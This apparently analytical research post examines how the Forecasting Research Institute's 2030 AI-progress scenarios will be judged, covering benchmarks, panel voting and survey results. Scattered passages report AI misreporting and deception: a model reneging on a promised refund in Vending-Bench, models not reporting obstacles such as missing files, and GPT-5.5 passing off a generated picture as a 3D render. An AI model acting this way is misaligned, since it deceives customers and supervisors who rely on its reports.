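Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that internal data like these discredit the benchmark trend. Extrapolating from benchmark scores gives the best models of September 2026 an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the horizon on real work inside OpenAI and 177 times the horizon inside Google, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. Comparing the same models on both measures reduces the ratios to 33 and 41.

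Some of the gap may come from requests that nobody could have fulfilled, an objection that Naam discusses. Researchers often ask for things that turn out not to work. If more than a fifth of requests were impossible, even a perfect agent would have no 80% horizon. Freelance jobs should be less affected, because clients usually ask for programs that can be built. These jobs probably fall between METR's tidy tasks and OpenAI's internal requests, but that leaves a range from minutes to more than a day.

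### Freelance projects

The benchmark closest to the freelance claim is SWE-Lancer, which OpenAI published in February 2025. It contains more than 1,400 real software jobs from the freelance site Upwork, worth $1 million in total, from $50 bug fixes to $32,000 features. The best model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed 26% of the coding jobs in the public part of the benchmark. That model is now very old, so the score mainly shows what AI could do when FRI wrote the scenarios. The benchmark also sorts jobs by price rather than by how many days they take, and the models can't ask the client to clarify a request.

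The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of freelance work. It has 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* puts the total at over 6,000 hours of professional work, an average of over 25 hours per project. The median project took about 11.5 hours and the median price was $200, according to Scale AI, which created the index with the Center for AI Safety. Human judges compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

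The best AI agent scored 2.5% when the index came out. Less than eight months later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported scores of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic has since released better models than Fable 5, so the current level is probably higher, but 15.8% is far short of "almost all".

But the index doesn't directly test the scenario's claim about freelance programming, because most of its projects are other kinds of work. One was to redraw an engagement ring in 3D, and Fable 5's version would disappoint a client. The agents also had no client feedback, although a second AI criticised each draft until it accepted the draft or the budget ran out. The budget was $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the others, so computing costs were below the median price of the work.

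On the index, the AI's success rate did not fall as projects took people longer, which makes it harder to justify measuring projects in days. The models failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but finished in minutes some work that takes a person hours. Length is a decent guide to difficulty in programming, where the moderate scenario uses it most precisely, but it may not be much of a guide for "multiday operational projects".

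Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that the projects in such benchmarks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a very high score wouldn't show that AI could do a whole profession. Someone running an operational project also has to work out what needs doing.

### Running a shop

The best-known tests of AI in day-to-day operations involve selling snacks. Vending-Bench, made by the AI testing company Andon Labs, is a simulation in which an agent starts with $500, orders stock by email, sets prices and tries to run a vending machine at a profit. In the first version, from early 2025, the best models could make a good profit in one run and fail in the next, for example after misreading a delivery date. Average profit doesn't show this inconsistency, which a shop owner would notice.

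Scores rose quickly. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 finished a simulated year on the second version with about $8,000, a record at the time. Andon Labs also reported that the model had promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay it, which a supervisor who checked only the final balance would have missed.

In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office in spring 2025. The model found suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers, while people restocked the shelves. It lost money, partly because employees talked it into discounts and it sold metal cubes below cost. For a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, the company used newer models with better tools and made them check prices and delivery times before promising anything. The shop mostly stopped losing money, but people could still talk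 the AI into bad deals.

These tests involve suppliers, budgets and unexpected problems, as the scenario's claim does, and they last much longer than a few days. But no single mistake costs much in a tuck shop, and the improvement in the second phase came partly from procedures that people had designed. If an executive has to design the procedures for each new project, the AI has taken over less of the work than "delegate" suggests.

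### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI tested models on its staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that six models attempted 11 realistic tasks in the first round, in October. The models had to gather context and use tools as an employee would, and Epoch graded them by the standards it applies to people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%.

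In the November round, Hong found that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82%, while GPT-6.2 Astra was still at 65%. The two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores, though. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre, but no model met the employee standard.

An average of 82% means that a typical piece of work earned 82% of the available marks, not that the model finished 82% of the tasks, and the missing marks can be for the parts that matter. On research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. A supervisor can quickly correct a badly labelled chart, but has to redo much of the analysis to discover that a report has left out its main result. Epoch's contractor result is perhaps more relevant to the freelance claim than the employee standard, since a freelancer is a contractor, but it is based on only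 one task.

### When an agent doesn't mention the problem

A supervisor who checks milestones or results relies heavily on what the agent reports. When OpenAI introduced GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November 2026, it disclosed that in two tests the new models failed to report obstacles, such as a missing file, more often than the previous model. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

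A missing file is a small problem if the agent reports it, because the supervisor can send the file. If the agent guesses at the contents instead, the supervisor receives something that looks finished. In the worked example above, unreported guesses like this would raise the share of failures that go unnoticed, and missing one failure in ten was enough to eliminate the savings.

In one Remote Labor Index project, a client wanted a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and realistic pictures of it. The Center for AI Safety found that GPT-5.5 produced a crude, untextured model and used an image generator to make an attractive picture that wasn't rendered from the model. Anyone who looked only at the picture would have accepted the job, so the judge had to open the 3D file to discover that the picture was fake.

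Using another AI as the supervisor doesn't solve this yet. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it to match human verdicts on older models, but it passed far too many projects by newer ones. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.25%. Hong found a related weakness at Epoch, where models preferred their own output to better human work. The automated judge ranked the models in roughly the right order, so it could help a company choose a model, but not decide whether to pay for a particular job.

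### Why did experts expect eight-hour tasks only by 2030?

In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panelists when an AI would achieve 80% success on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median expert gave a 50% chance by 2030. The median superforecaster gave the same chance by 2028, and the median member of the public by 2037. Yet the panel had leaned towards the moderate scenario, in which AI does almost all five-day jobs by the end of 2030.

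The conflict is real, at least for software. The slow scenario has AI doing about half of eight-hour jobs, so an AI that did 80% of them would be past it. The curve used above gives a 50% horizon of eight hours for the slow scenario, 40 hours for the experts' forecast and, if "almost all" means 95%, about 1,200 hours for the moderate scenario. On a logarithmic scale, the experts' forecast is only about a third of the way from slow to moderate.

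The two answers can still be compatible, because someone could expect the software claim to fail and still choose the moderate scenario as the best match because of its other claims. Supervision could also explain part of the difference. METR's agents work alone, while a freelancer's client gives feedback, and OpenAI's data suggest that a little human help can more than double the success rate on long tasks. A separate question in the economic effects study was about AI's reliability with minimal oversight, so the answers to it shouldn't be read as forecasts for closely supervised projects either.

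Some panelists' forecasts may have depended as much on the limits of METR's benchmark as on AI progress. METR had warned that its measurements were unreliable above 16 hours, and an AI with an 80% horizon of eight hours would probably have a 50% horizon well above that. A forecaster who expected METR to take years to build a better test could reasonably choose a later date.

The most likely explanation, though, is that the experts' date was too late. The same experts expected the 80% horizon to rise from 1.5 hours in April 2026 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, slightly more than one doubling in about eight months. Reaching eight hours would then take only one and a quarter more doublings, but their median forecast put that three or four years later. Medians from separate questions don't have to describe any one person's view, but such a sudden slowdown is hard to explain. Mythos reached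 3.1 hours before the survey closed. At the pace METR recently measured, the eight-hour milestone would have arrived in about October 2026.

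## How a panel turns the scenario into one verdict

FRI's question offers only three scenarios, and by 2030 AI will probably be ahead of the moderate scenario in some areas and behind it in others. Even if judges agreed about laboratories, novels and delegated projects separately, they would still have to combine the answers to choose one scenario. FRI therefore plans to ask a panel of experts for an overall judgement.

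### The poll in December 2030

That December, FRI will ask the LEAP panel, or a similar group, "Which scenario best matches the level of AI capabilities progress to date?" Each panelist will choose one of the three, so the result will be a set of percentages, such as 25% slow, 60% moderate and 15% rapid. FRI's resolution criteria don't include a discussion among the panelists or a shared file of evidence.

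When FRI first asked the question, it told forecasters that the panel was 40% computer scientists, 35% policy experts, 15% people from industry and 10% economists. If the mix has changed significantly by 2030, or the panel no longer exists, FRI will recruit a new panel in those proportions. It may well need to, because it has planned only "at least three years" of surveys and the vote comes five and a half years after the launch.

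These proportions don't match the 339 experts who took part in the first three surveys, of whom only 22% were computer scientists and 20% were economists. The mismatch probably matters little. If computer scientists were ten percentage points more likely than everyone else to vote for the moderate scenario, raising their share from 22% to 40% would add only 1.8 points to the moderate vote. Murphy and colleagues also found that experts from different fields gave similar forecasts.

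FRI files this poll under "ground truth", the same label it uses for scores on the FrontierMath benchmark. The label is correct in the narrow sense that the LEAP question is about how many panelists will choose each scenario, and counting the votes settles that. But the count measures what experts think of AI, not what AI can do. If experts were wrong about a FrontierMath score, Epoch AI's published figure would correct them. If most of the panel overlooked a robot that met every household claim, their vote would still decide the answer. FRI could have resolved its question about AI's effect on society by 2040 by panel vote too, but chose not to.

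Many of the voters will also have made forecasts, and FRI awards prizes for accuracy. Nobody could gain much by voting to make their own forecasts look more accurate, since one vote in 339 moves a percentage by 0.3 points. Pride may be a bigger problem, because someone who has argued since 2025 that progress would be rapid may find it easy to see rapid progress in 2030. If many panelists are like this, the vote will partly reflect what they already believed in 2025. A panel of people who had never made forecasts would avoid the problem, but it is only FRI's second choice.

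### One world, three verdicts

Suppose that at the end of 2030 AI has reached the rapid scenario in research, the moderate scenario in writing and agency, and only the slow scenario in robotics. Autonomous researchers do years of work in weeks. AI drafts publishable novels and runs multiday projects. Household robots can empty a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with occasional help. Even if every panelist agreed about all of this, they could still disagree about the verdict, because there are several sensible ways to combine the areas.

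One rule is to require every clause of a scenario to be true. This rejects all three scenarios. The slow one fails because human-run labs no longer make almost all the breakthroughs, the moderate one because the inventions are revolutionary, and the rapid one because the robots fall short. A more lenient rule treats each scenario as a set of minimum standards and picks the highest one that AI meets in full. The verdict is then slow, however much science AI has done, because robots that need help with the dishes don't meet the moderate standard.

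A second rule takes the middle value. In order, the four areas are slow, moderate, moderate and rapid, so the verdict is moderate. This rule ignores how extreme the outer values are. The verdict would be the same if robots had made no progress since 2025, or if AI had cured every known disease.

A third rule gives each area a weight. Let slow count as 1, moderate as 2 and rapid as 3. Writing and agency both score 2, so the weighted average is

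2 + *r* − *b*

where *r* is the weight on research and *b* the weight on robotics. The verdict is the nearest scenario, which is moderate unless the two weights differ by more than 0.5.

| Judge | Research | Writing | Agency | Robotics | Average | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights all areas equally | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 2.0 | Moderate |
| Cares mostly about science | 70% | 5% | 15% | 10% | 2.6 | Rapid |
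| Cares mostly about physical work | 10% | 5% | 15% | 70% | 1.4 | Slow |

The averages also depend on the scenarios being equally far apart, which they are not. If the third judge thought the step from moderate to rapid was three times as big as the step from slow to moderate, and so counted rapid as 5, their average would rise to 1.6 and their verdict would change to moderate.

Giving each claim the same weight wouldn't be any more neutral, because robotics would count three times as much as research. Three of the moderate scenario's ten claims are about robotics and only one is about research, mainly because FRI described cars, homes and factories separately but put all of science into one sentence.

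FRI has ruled out the first rule. It told forecasters that they might see slow progress in some capabilities and faster progress in others, and asked which scenario fitted best "in sum". Connacher Murphy, replying to comments on Bouchard's post, added that a scenario can be the best match even if some of its capabilities are missing, and that FRI isn't looking for the minimum across them. The other two rules remain possible, but FRI gives no weights for the third. The economic effects study asked people to divide 100 points among the five indicators according to their importance for the economy, and a voter judging capabilities has no particular reason to use those weights.

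Many panelists may not use a rule. The question is three and a half pages long, as the pseudonymous writer titotal pointed out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts* (2025), and the median expert spent only about seven to nine minutes on each survey question. A panelist in a hurry could reasonably skip details such as the dishwashers and compare only the opening sentences, which describe AI as an assistant, a collaborator or a rival to the best human minds. In the world described above, AI that does years of research in weeks sounds like a rival, so this shortcut might well lead the panelist to vote for rapid.

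In that world, a panel of 100 might split three ways. Fifteen require every clause to be met and vote slow, 65 use the middle value or fairly even weights and vote moderate, and 20 care mostly about science and vote rapid. They would disagree only about how to combine AI's abilities into one verdict, but an outsider who saw the 15/65/20 split would naturally conclude that they disagreed about what AI could do.

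This is also a problem for conditional forecasts. An economist who predicts growth "in the moderate scenario" has read about factory robots that switch between tasks and may have included their effect on manufacturing. The panel could then choose the moderate scenario even though no such robots exist. If growth turned out lower than predicted, it would be unclear whether the economist had misjudged the economics or had forecast growth for a world with those robots.

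### Robo-taxis and household robots

The unevenness in this example is quite plausible. By late 2026 AI had proved some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics, but there is less evidence about the moderate scenario's robots, and most of it dates from 2025 or earlier.

In April 2025 Waymo reported more than 250,000 paid driverless rides a week in the United States, which Murphy and colleagues estimated at 0.27% of the country's ride-hailing trips. That was before the first LEAP survey, and the service has had more than a year and a half to grow since then. But the number of rides is weak evidence for the scenario's claim, which requires Level 5. The median expert expected vehicles at Level 4 or above to provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips in 2030. At the 2024 level of demand, that would be about 2.7 million rides a day, or 75 times as many as Waymo provided in April 2025, and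 it could happen without any Level 5 vehicles. A panelist who took a driverless taxi to work every morning in 2030 might still have to conclude that the claim had failed because the taxis didn't operate in the mountains, though some panelists will surely be less strict.

For household robots, there are several forecasts but little direct evidence. The Metaculus median for a "reliable and general" robot is mid-2032. Bouchard cited two other sources in a comment on titotal's post. Adam Jonas, a Morgan Stanley analyst known for his optimism about robots, expected a general-purpose humanoid for household chores to take about another decade, until around 2035. An expert panel in 2020 and 2021 had estimated that 47% of the time people spend washing dishes could be automated within ten years. Bouchard found the 47% figure confusing, with good reason, since it is unclear what automating that share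 of the work would look like.

She offered these forecasts as evidence that the slow scenario was too ambitious, but they are better evidence about the moderate one. The slow scenario's robot sometimes needs help, so it isn't reliable and general. The moderate scenario's robot has to manage any American home without guidance, which makes it much closer to the robots Metaculus and Jonas were forecasting. If their dates are right, the moderate scenario's claim about robots will probably still be false when the panel votes.

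The economic effects study had a separate, more precise question about household robots. It asked for the probability that the median member of an expert panel would agree, at the end of 2030, that people could buy a single robot able to do at least four of five chores as well as the median human, succeeding in more than 99% of attempts. The chores were filling and emptying the dishwasher, doing the laundry, unloading groceries, cooking basic meals and vacuuming. In a home that runs the dishwasher every day, a robot that failed 1% of the time would fail about once every three months. This standard is more demanding than the scenario's in most ways, but it would be easier to check, because a magazine could buy the robot and count how often it fails.

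This suggests that panelists are most likely to find the moderate scenario unmet in robotics, so the choice of rule could decide the result. It doesn't establish what the best household robot of December 2026 can do.

### The missing option

A forecaster who expects AI to stagnate has no obvious scenario to choose, because even the slow one includes considerable progress. Bouchard called this a major flaw. In her preferred lowest scenario, AI would more or less stagnate until 2031 or make only modest, incremental progress.

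Her main worry was anchoring, the tendency of people's answers to drift towards numbers or options they have just seen. If even the least impressive scenario offered is impressive, respondents may assume that the survey's designers know something and treat it as the minimum. Bouchard gave two examples of how much wording can matter. In a 2023 survey by FRI, the median answer for the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages. It was 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, when they answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance of full automation by 2047 when asked about "tasks" and by 2116 when asked about "occupations".

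Murphy replied that "best matching" covers outcomes outside the range of the three scenarios. For example, if AI stagnates, the slow scenario is still the closest. He also argued that every extra scenario makes a survey longer and that tired respondents give worse answers, so FRI used this question for a simple overview and other questions for the extremes.

The first reply answers the logical objection, because a forecaster who is certain of stagnation can predict that everyone will vote slow and will be right if progress does stagnate. But people can understand what "best matching" means and still be influenced by the options in front of them, and the reply doesn't address this psychological effect.

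Nobody knows how large that influence was. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a major grant to FRI, argued in the comments that respondents gave the slow scenario only a modest share, so they can't have thought it a very high bar. Bouchard answered that a high share would have been equally easy to explain away, as proof that respondents had seen past the framing. She is right that one version of a question can't show how its wording affected the answers. To measure that, FRI would have to give a second version to a random half of the panel.

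As a rough calculation, suppose that a forecaster privately gives stagnation a 50% chance, the slow scenario 30%, the moderate 15% and the rapid 5%, and that seeing a list of options pulls their answers 30% of the way towards equal shares.

| | Stagnation | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private view | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% |
| Answer with four options | 42.5% | 28.5% | 18% | 11% |
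| Answer with three options | not offered | 66% | 20.5% | 13.5% |

The missing option adds 2.5 points each to the moderate and rapid scenarios. That is worth fixing, but most of the distortion would remain with four options, because the forecaster has to divide 100% among a short list. The 30% is a guess. The effect would be larger for people who pay less attention, but much smaller than the factor of 750,000 in Bouchard's example, which, as Murphy noted, comes from how hard it is to measure tiny probabilities.

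People read the slow scenario very differently. In December 2025, Bouchard put the chance of AI reaching the scenario's capabilities by the end of 2030 at well below 1 in 1,000. Her estimate already looks badly wrong for software, since METR's latest results suggest that the best models can do about half of tasks that take a person a working week. The household robot is probably the hardest remaining part of the scenario.

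According to Murphy, some panelists thought AI had already achieved the slow scenario in 2025, so for them it was in effect the stagnation option Bouchard wanted. Bouchard thought the same scenario described something close to artificial general intelligence. Two people could give it the same percentage and expect completely different futures. Another commenter suggested defining the slow scenario as no significant improvement on 2025 and asking separately what AI could already do. Murphy said FRI had tested versions with a section on current capabilities but was wary of the extra length.

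That is a fair reason to leave out a full section, but the question could still have included a one-line option such as "less progress than in the slow scenario", which would have taken a few seconds to read. Tereick conceded that something like it might have improved the question. Without it, any forecast of growth in the slow scenario has to cover everything from a collapse in AI investment to progress that puts robots in kitchens. The rapid scenario has the same problem at the other end, because it is the best match for any more extreme future. Only the moderate scenario is bounded on both sides, so forecasts conditional on it cover a limited range of futures.

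### Vote share and probability

LEAP asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario, not how likely each scenario was. The answers are therefore predicted vote shares, but FRI's original report presented their averages as probabilities, including a "23% chance" of the rapid scenario.

Bouchard noticed the difference and compared it to an election. A model that expects Joe Biden to get 55% of the vote doesn't give him a 55% chance of winning, and his chance might be 70% or 90%. The same gap appears with three scenarios. Suppose that a forecaster thinks the panel will vote in one of two ways:

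| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| First possible vote (60% likely) | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Second possible vote (40% likely) | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Expected vote share | 32% | 52% | 16% |
| Chance of coming first | 40% | 60% | 0% |

The expected share for slow is 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 50% = 32%, and the other two work the same way. A scenario's chance of coming first is the sum of the probabilities of the votes it wins. Moderate wins the first vote and slow wins the second. Rapid wins neither, so its chance of coming first is zero, even though its expected share is 16%. A newspaper that reported that share as a 16% chance of rapid progress would misrepresent the forecaster.

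A third quantity is the forecaster's own probability that progress will be rapid, which is what most readers want to know. titotal gives an example in which somebody puts this at 23%. They also think that the panel would most often choose rapid 90% of the time if progress really was rapid, and 20% of the time if it wasn't. Their probability that rapid comes first is then

0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 ≈ 0.36

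which is more than half as high again as their own belief. The error inflates the figure because there are many more slow or moderate futures in which the panel could mistakenly say "rapid" than rapid ones in which it could fail to.

A forecaster's best answer depends on how FRI scores it. titotal reports that FRI uses the squared error. As with the Brier score, the best answer is then the expected share, which is the average of the possible shares weighted by their probabilities. In the table, an answer of 32 for slow has an expected penalty of 216. A forecaster who misread the question and gave slow's chance of coming first, 40, would have an expected penalty of 280. If FRI used the absolute error instead, the best answer would be 20, the share in the more likely vote. Few people will work this out in the middle of a long survey, and titotal doubts that they should have to.

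Scoring by squared error also resolves a puzzle that Bouchard raised. She imagined asking what percentage of volcanologists will say, in 2050, that the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull has erupted again. Almost all of them will say yes or almost all will say no, so she thought that someone who put the chance of an eruption at 51% would have to answer 100%. Under squared error, that person's best answer is 51%. When a panel is sure to be unanimous and correct, the expected share, the chance of coming first and the probability of the event are all the same number. They differ when the panel is divided, and a panel looking at very uneven progress will probably be divided.

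It is unclear how many respondents understood which number FRI wanted. David Mathers, one of the forecasters, said in the comments on Bouchard's post that he had taken it to be the chance of a scenario winning. The main text of FRI's report described the results as if the question had been about progress itself, while a footnote described them as if it had been about the probability of the panel's choice. The wording of the survey may have added to the confusion. The question about other panelists' votes was followed by an instruction to select the scenario that "best represents your views", and some respondents may have done only that.

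FRI corrected the report after titotal contacted the team. It now says the average expert thinks "23% of LEAP panelists" will say that AI most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. FRI also changed the wording in *Introducing LEAP* (2025), its announcement of the panel, according to a comment on that post. Copies of the original report, with its "23% chance", still circulate.

The correction makes the description match the question, but it can't recover what each respondent meant. FRI defended the question itself, arguing that a prediction about a vote can be checked, unlike an opinion about whether progress was "really" rapid. Ezra Karger, another of the report's authors, gave the example of a stubborn panelist, Bob, who will say "rapid" whatever happens. Bob's own view is useless, but his prediction of what his colleagues will say may still be useful.

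titotal's reply is that a single number can't separate Bob's view of AI from his view of the panel. A forecaster might predict a 50% vote for rapid because they think rapid progress is a coin toss, or because they think the panelists will vote at random whatever happens. titotal would ask three questions instead: how likely each scenario is, how likely each is to be the panel's most common choice, and, if a scenario does come true, what percentage of the panel will recognise it. FRI could score the second directly, and the third for whichever scenario occurred, though deciding that would again need a judge. The first would have no score, but it would tell readers what the expert believes. This seems clearly better than the original, and the extra length is small next to three and a half pages of instructions.

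Karger also objected that the error hardly affected the report, which had five main findings and several pieces of evidence for each. titotal accepted this. But people who want to know whether AI will transform the world by 2030 tend to quote this question, usually without the footnotes.

### The quantity in the economic effects study

The economic effects study used the same scenarios but asked respondents to imagine a panel of experts at the end of 2030 and give the probability that each scenario would be "the most commonly selected option". The bottom row of the table above shows this probability. With the same beliefs, the forecaster in that example would answer 52% for moderate in LEAP and 60% in the economic effects study, and 16% and 0% for rapid.

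Which survey gives the higher figure depends on how popular the scenario is. A clear favourite usually has a higher chance of coming first than its expected share of the votes, while a scenario that appeals only to a minority has a lower chance. The two surveys give about the same figure for a scenario that would get nearly all the votes or almost none.

The question was clearer than LEAP's in one respect, because it included a reminder that respondents might be uncertain about both the level of AI capabilities and how much the experts would disagree about them. But it also showed respondents the average LEAP forecasts. Although FRI correctly labelled these as percentages of panelists, a respondent who used them as a starting point would have been adjusting a vote share to get a probability. The question also included the instruction to select the scenario that best represented one's own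 views.

The study also defines its panel less precisely than LEAP does. The panel includes AI experts from academia and industry, economists and policy experts, but the study doesn't state their proportions, and the question has no rule for ties. The winning scenario doesn't need a majority. If the vote were 33% slow, 34% moderate and 33% rapid, the moderate scenario would win even though about two-thirds of the experts had chosen a different one.

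In their announcement, Karger and colleagues describe the answers as the probability that a scenario "would most closely match the world in 2030". This includes the best-match condition but leaves out the panel. Leaving out the panel makes a negligible difference for someone who trusts the experts to judge correctly, but it could make a large one for someone who thinks they will be too easily impressed, or too slow to notice progress outside their own field.

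### Rewarding forecasters when the answer is an opinion

FRI can score LEAP's forecasts in the ordinary way once the panel has voted. If a forecaster predicted 32/52/16 and the vote was 20/60/20, the squared errors would be 144, 64 and 16, a total of 224. However, the forecaster has to wait until 2031 for the score.

FRI told forecasters that it might also use an "intersubjective" metric, which scores people against the judgements of others. Murphy cited two such methods, published by Witkowski and colleagues in 2017 and Karger and colleagues in 2021, and said that both rely on the wisdom of crowds. This is the tendency of a crowd's average judgement to be more accurate than most of the individual ones.

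In a simple version, FRI would divide the forecasters into two groups and score each person in the first by how close they came to the second group's average. If that average is 50% for the moderate scenario, somebody who answered 54% gets a penalty of 16 (4 squared), and somebody who answered 70% gets 400 (20 squared). Forecasters don't know the average in advance, but if they expect the second group to be honest and to have seen the same evidence, their best guess at it will usually be close to their own honest estimate. They therefore have a reason to think hard and report that estimate. FRI can also pay the prizes within weeks.

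The method works less well for people who know something that others don't. Suppose an engineer has watched an unannounced robot clear up a stranger's kitchen perfectly and now expects 80% of the panel to vote moderate in 2030, but expects the other forecasters, who haven't seen the robot, to say 50%. To win the prize, the engineer should answer 50% and not mention the robot. Scoring against the actual vote would reward the engineer for answering 80%, as long as the panel has heard of the robot by then. This is a strong reason to wait for the vote before scoring forecasts in a survey that recruits experts partly for their inside knowledge.

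None of this gives the voters a reason to be honest in December 2030. One possible remedy is the Bayesian truth serum, a method that a commenter on titotal's post mentioned in another context. Each voter would choose a scenario, predict how everyone else will vote, and earn a bonus if their choice turned out to be more popular than the group had predicted. If 30% voted rapid when the average prediction was 20%, the rapid voters would be rewarded. The method assumes that people who sincerely hold an opinion tend to think it more common than other people do, so they should expect the group to underestimate it. The bonus would discourage voters from choosing a scenario just because they had forecast it in 2025, but it wouldn't help them decide how to weigh a dishwasher against a cure for cancer.

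## What forecasters answered, and what can be compared

Experts, superforecasters and the public have nearly all rated the moderate scenario most likely, giving it between 41% and 55%. They differ more on how to divide the rest between slow and rapid progress, and their answers also vary between surveys.

| Survey | Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Means** | | | | |
| LEAP, summer 2025 (vote shares) | Experts | 28 | 49 | 23 |
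| Economic effects study | Economists | 38.6 | 47.4 | 14.0 |
| Economic effects study | Superforecasters | 45.0 | 42.4 | 12.6 |
| Economic effects study | Public | 40.8 | 41.0 | 18.1 |
| **Medians (middle half of answers)** | | | | |
| Economic effects study | All experts | 30.0 (18–60) | 50.0 (30–60) | 10.0 (5–20) |
| LEAP, February 2026 | All experts | 23.7 (12–31) | 50.2 (40–60) | 20.0 (10–30) |
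| Economic effects study | Economists | 39.9 (17–60) | 50.0 (30–63) | 10.0 (7–20) |
| LEAP, February 2026 | Economists | 25.0 (15–40) | 50.0 (40–60) | 20.0 (10–30) |
| Economic effects study | AI industry and policy | 30.0 (17–60) | 50.0 (30–60) | 15.0 (5–20) |
| LEAP, February 2026 | AI industry and policy | 20.0 (10–30) | 55.0 (45–61) | 23.0 (12–30) |
| Economic effects study | Superforecasters | 40.5 (30–66) | 46.0 (30–55) | 10.0 (5–15) |
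| LEAP, February 2026 | Superforecasters | 26.0 (15–34) | 54.0 (48–62) | 15.0 (10–28) |
| Economic effects study | Public | 30.0 (20–60) | 45.0 (30–55) | 19.0 (5–25) |
| LEAP, February 2026 | Public | 28.0 (20–35) | 49.0 (40–55) | 20.0 (15–29) |

All figures are percentages. The 49 in the first row is 100 minus the other two figures. That row contains expected vote shares, following the corrected wording quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025). In the economic effects study, respondents instead estimated each scenario's chance of getting the most votes.

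The means and medians should not be compared. A few economists gave the rapid scenario a high probability, which raises the group's mean to 14% but leaves its median at 10%. Medians also don't have to add up to 100%, and those for all experts in the economic effects study add up to 90%. The fall in LEAP's figure from 23% in 2025 to 20% in 2026 may not mean that its experts became more sceptical, because one figure is a mean of vote shares and the other is a median.

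The last of these surveys closed on 2 March 2026, before the proofs of famous conjectures and METR's latest time horizons, so the figures are a poor guide to what the same people think now.

### Disagreement within each group

The groups in the economic effects study gave similar answers on average. According to Karger and colleagues, economists gave the moderate and rapid scenarios a combined 61%, AI experts 62%, superforecasters 55% and the public 59%.

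Individuals disagreed much more, so knowing that someone is an economist barely helps predict how fast they expect AI to progress. A quarter of the economists put the chance of the slow scenario at about 17% or less, and another quarter put it at 60% or more.

The 61% also depends on which scenarios one adds together. Karger and colleagues use it to show that most respondents expect significant progress, which is fair. But the same economists gave the slow and moderate scenarios a combined 86%, so it would be equally accurate to say that they doubt AI will match the best humans by 2030. On average, they gave no single scenario a majority.

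### Why do the surveys differ?

The median expert gave the rapid scenario 10% in the economic effects study and 20% in LEAP's February survey. Karger and colleagues suggest that the people sampled and the timing explain the difference.

Experts gave the rapid scenario a higher probability in LEAP than in the economic effects study. Economists gave it 20% in LEAP and 10% in the economic effects study, and AI industry and policy experts gave it 23% and 15%. Because the gap remains within each profession, the main reason can't be that economists made up 57% of the experts in the economic effects study and only 23% in LEAP. The kind of economist may matter more. LEAP recruited economists who study AI, while only 24 of the 69 economists in the economic effects study were recruited for work on AI, and most of the others study growth and technology in general. But this wouldn't explain why superforecasters,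 who qualify in the same way for both surveys, also gave the rapid scenario a higher probability in LEAP.

Timing probably explains part of the gap. The economic effects study ran from October to February, and LEAP's question ran from 9 February to 2 March. There is some evidence that opinions were changing. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the same panelists about AI's effect on society by 2040 in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026. On a ten-level scale, where electricity is level 8 and agriculture level 9, the average forecast rose by 0.20 among experts, 0.39 among superforecasters and 0.07 among the public. The public's forecasts also differ least between the two scenario surveys. This evidence is indirect because the 2040 question was about AI's impact rather than its capabilities, and the second round came after both scenario surveys had closed.

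Neither reason explains why the answers in LEAP were so much closer together. The public's median for the slow scenario was about the same in both surveys, but the middle half of answers ran from 20% to 60% in the economic effects study and only from 20% to 35% in LEAP. Every other group's range was also narrower in LEAP.

The wording may explain this, since expected vote shares are usually less extreme than chances of coming first. LEAP's February survey was a shortened version of the economic effects study, so it probably asked for probabilities too. But LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, and many of them had answered the vote-share version in 2025. Some may have assumed the question hadn't changed and given a vote share again.

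Respondents in the economic effects study also saw LEAP's earlier averages, which were 29.8% for slow, 47.9% for moderate and 22.3% for rapid. If these figures influenced their answers, the two surveys' results are closer than they would otherwise have been. For example, if each economist's answer moved 30% of the way towards the displayed figures, the economists' mean without them would have been about 10% for rapid instead of 14.0%, and about 42% for slow instead of 38.6%. Their mean for moderate, 47.4%, would hardly have changed because it was within a point of the displayed figure. That closeness could be a coincidence or a result of showing them the figure.

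Comparing groups within the same survey avoids most of these problems. To measure how opinion changes over time, FRI would have to ask the same people exactly the same scenario question again, as it did with the question about society.

### Growth in each scenario

Shared scenarios make it easier to compare what people think AI will do to the economy. Before the economic effects study, most comparisons relied on separate publications, and *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collected 14 of them. Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, assuming it affects 4.6% of work tasks within ten years. At the other extreme, an Epoch AI model projects that the world economy will grow by 30% a year by 2035, with full automation within decades. These two figures rest on different assumptions about AI, so they don't show what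 the researchers would predict for the same AI.

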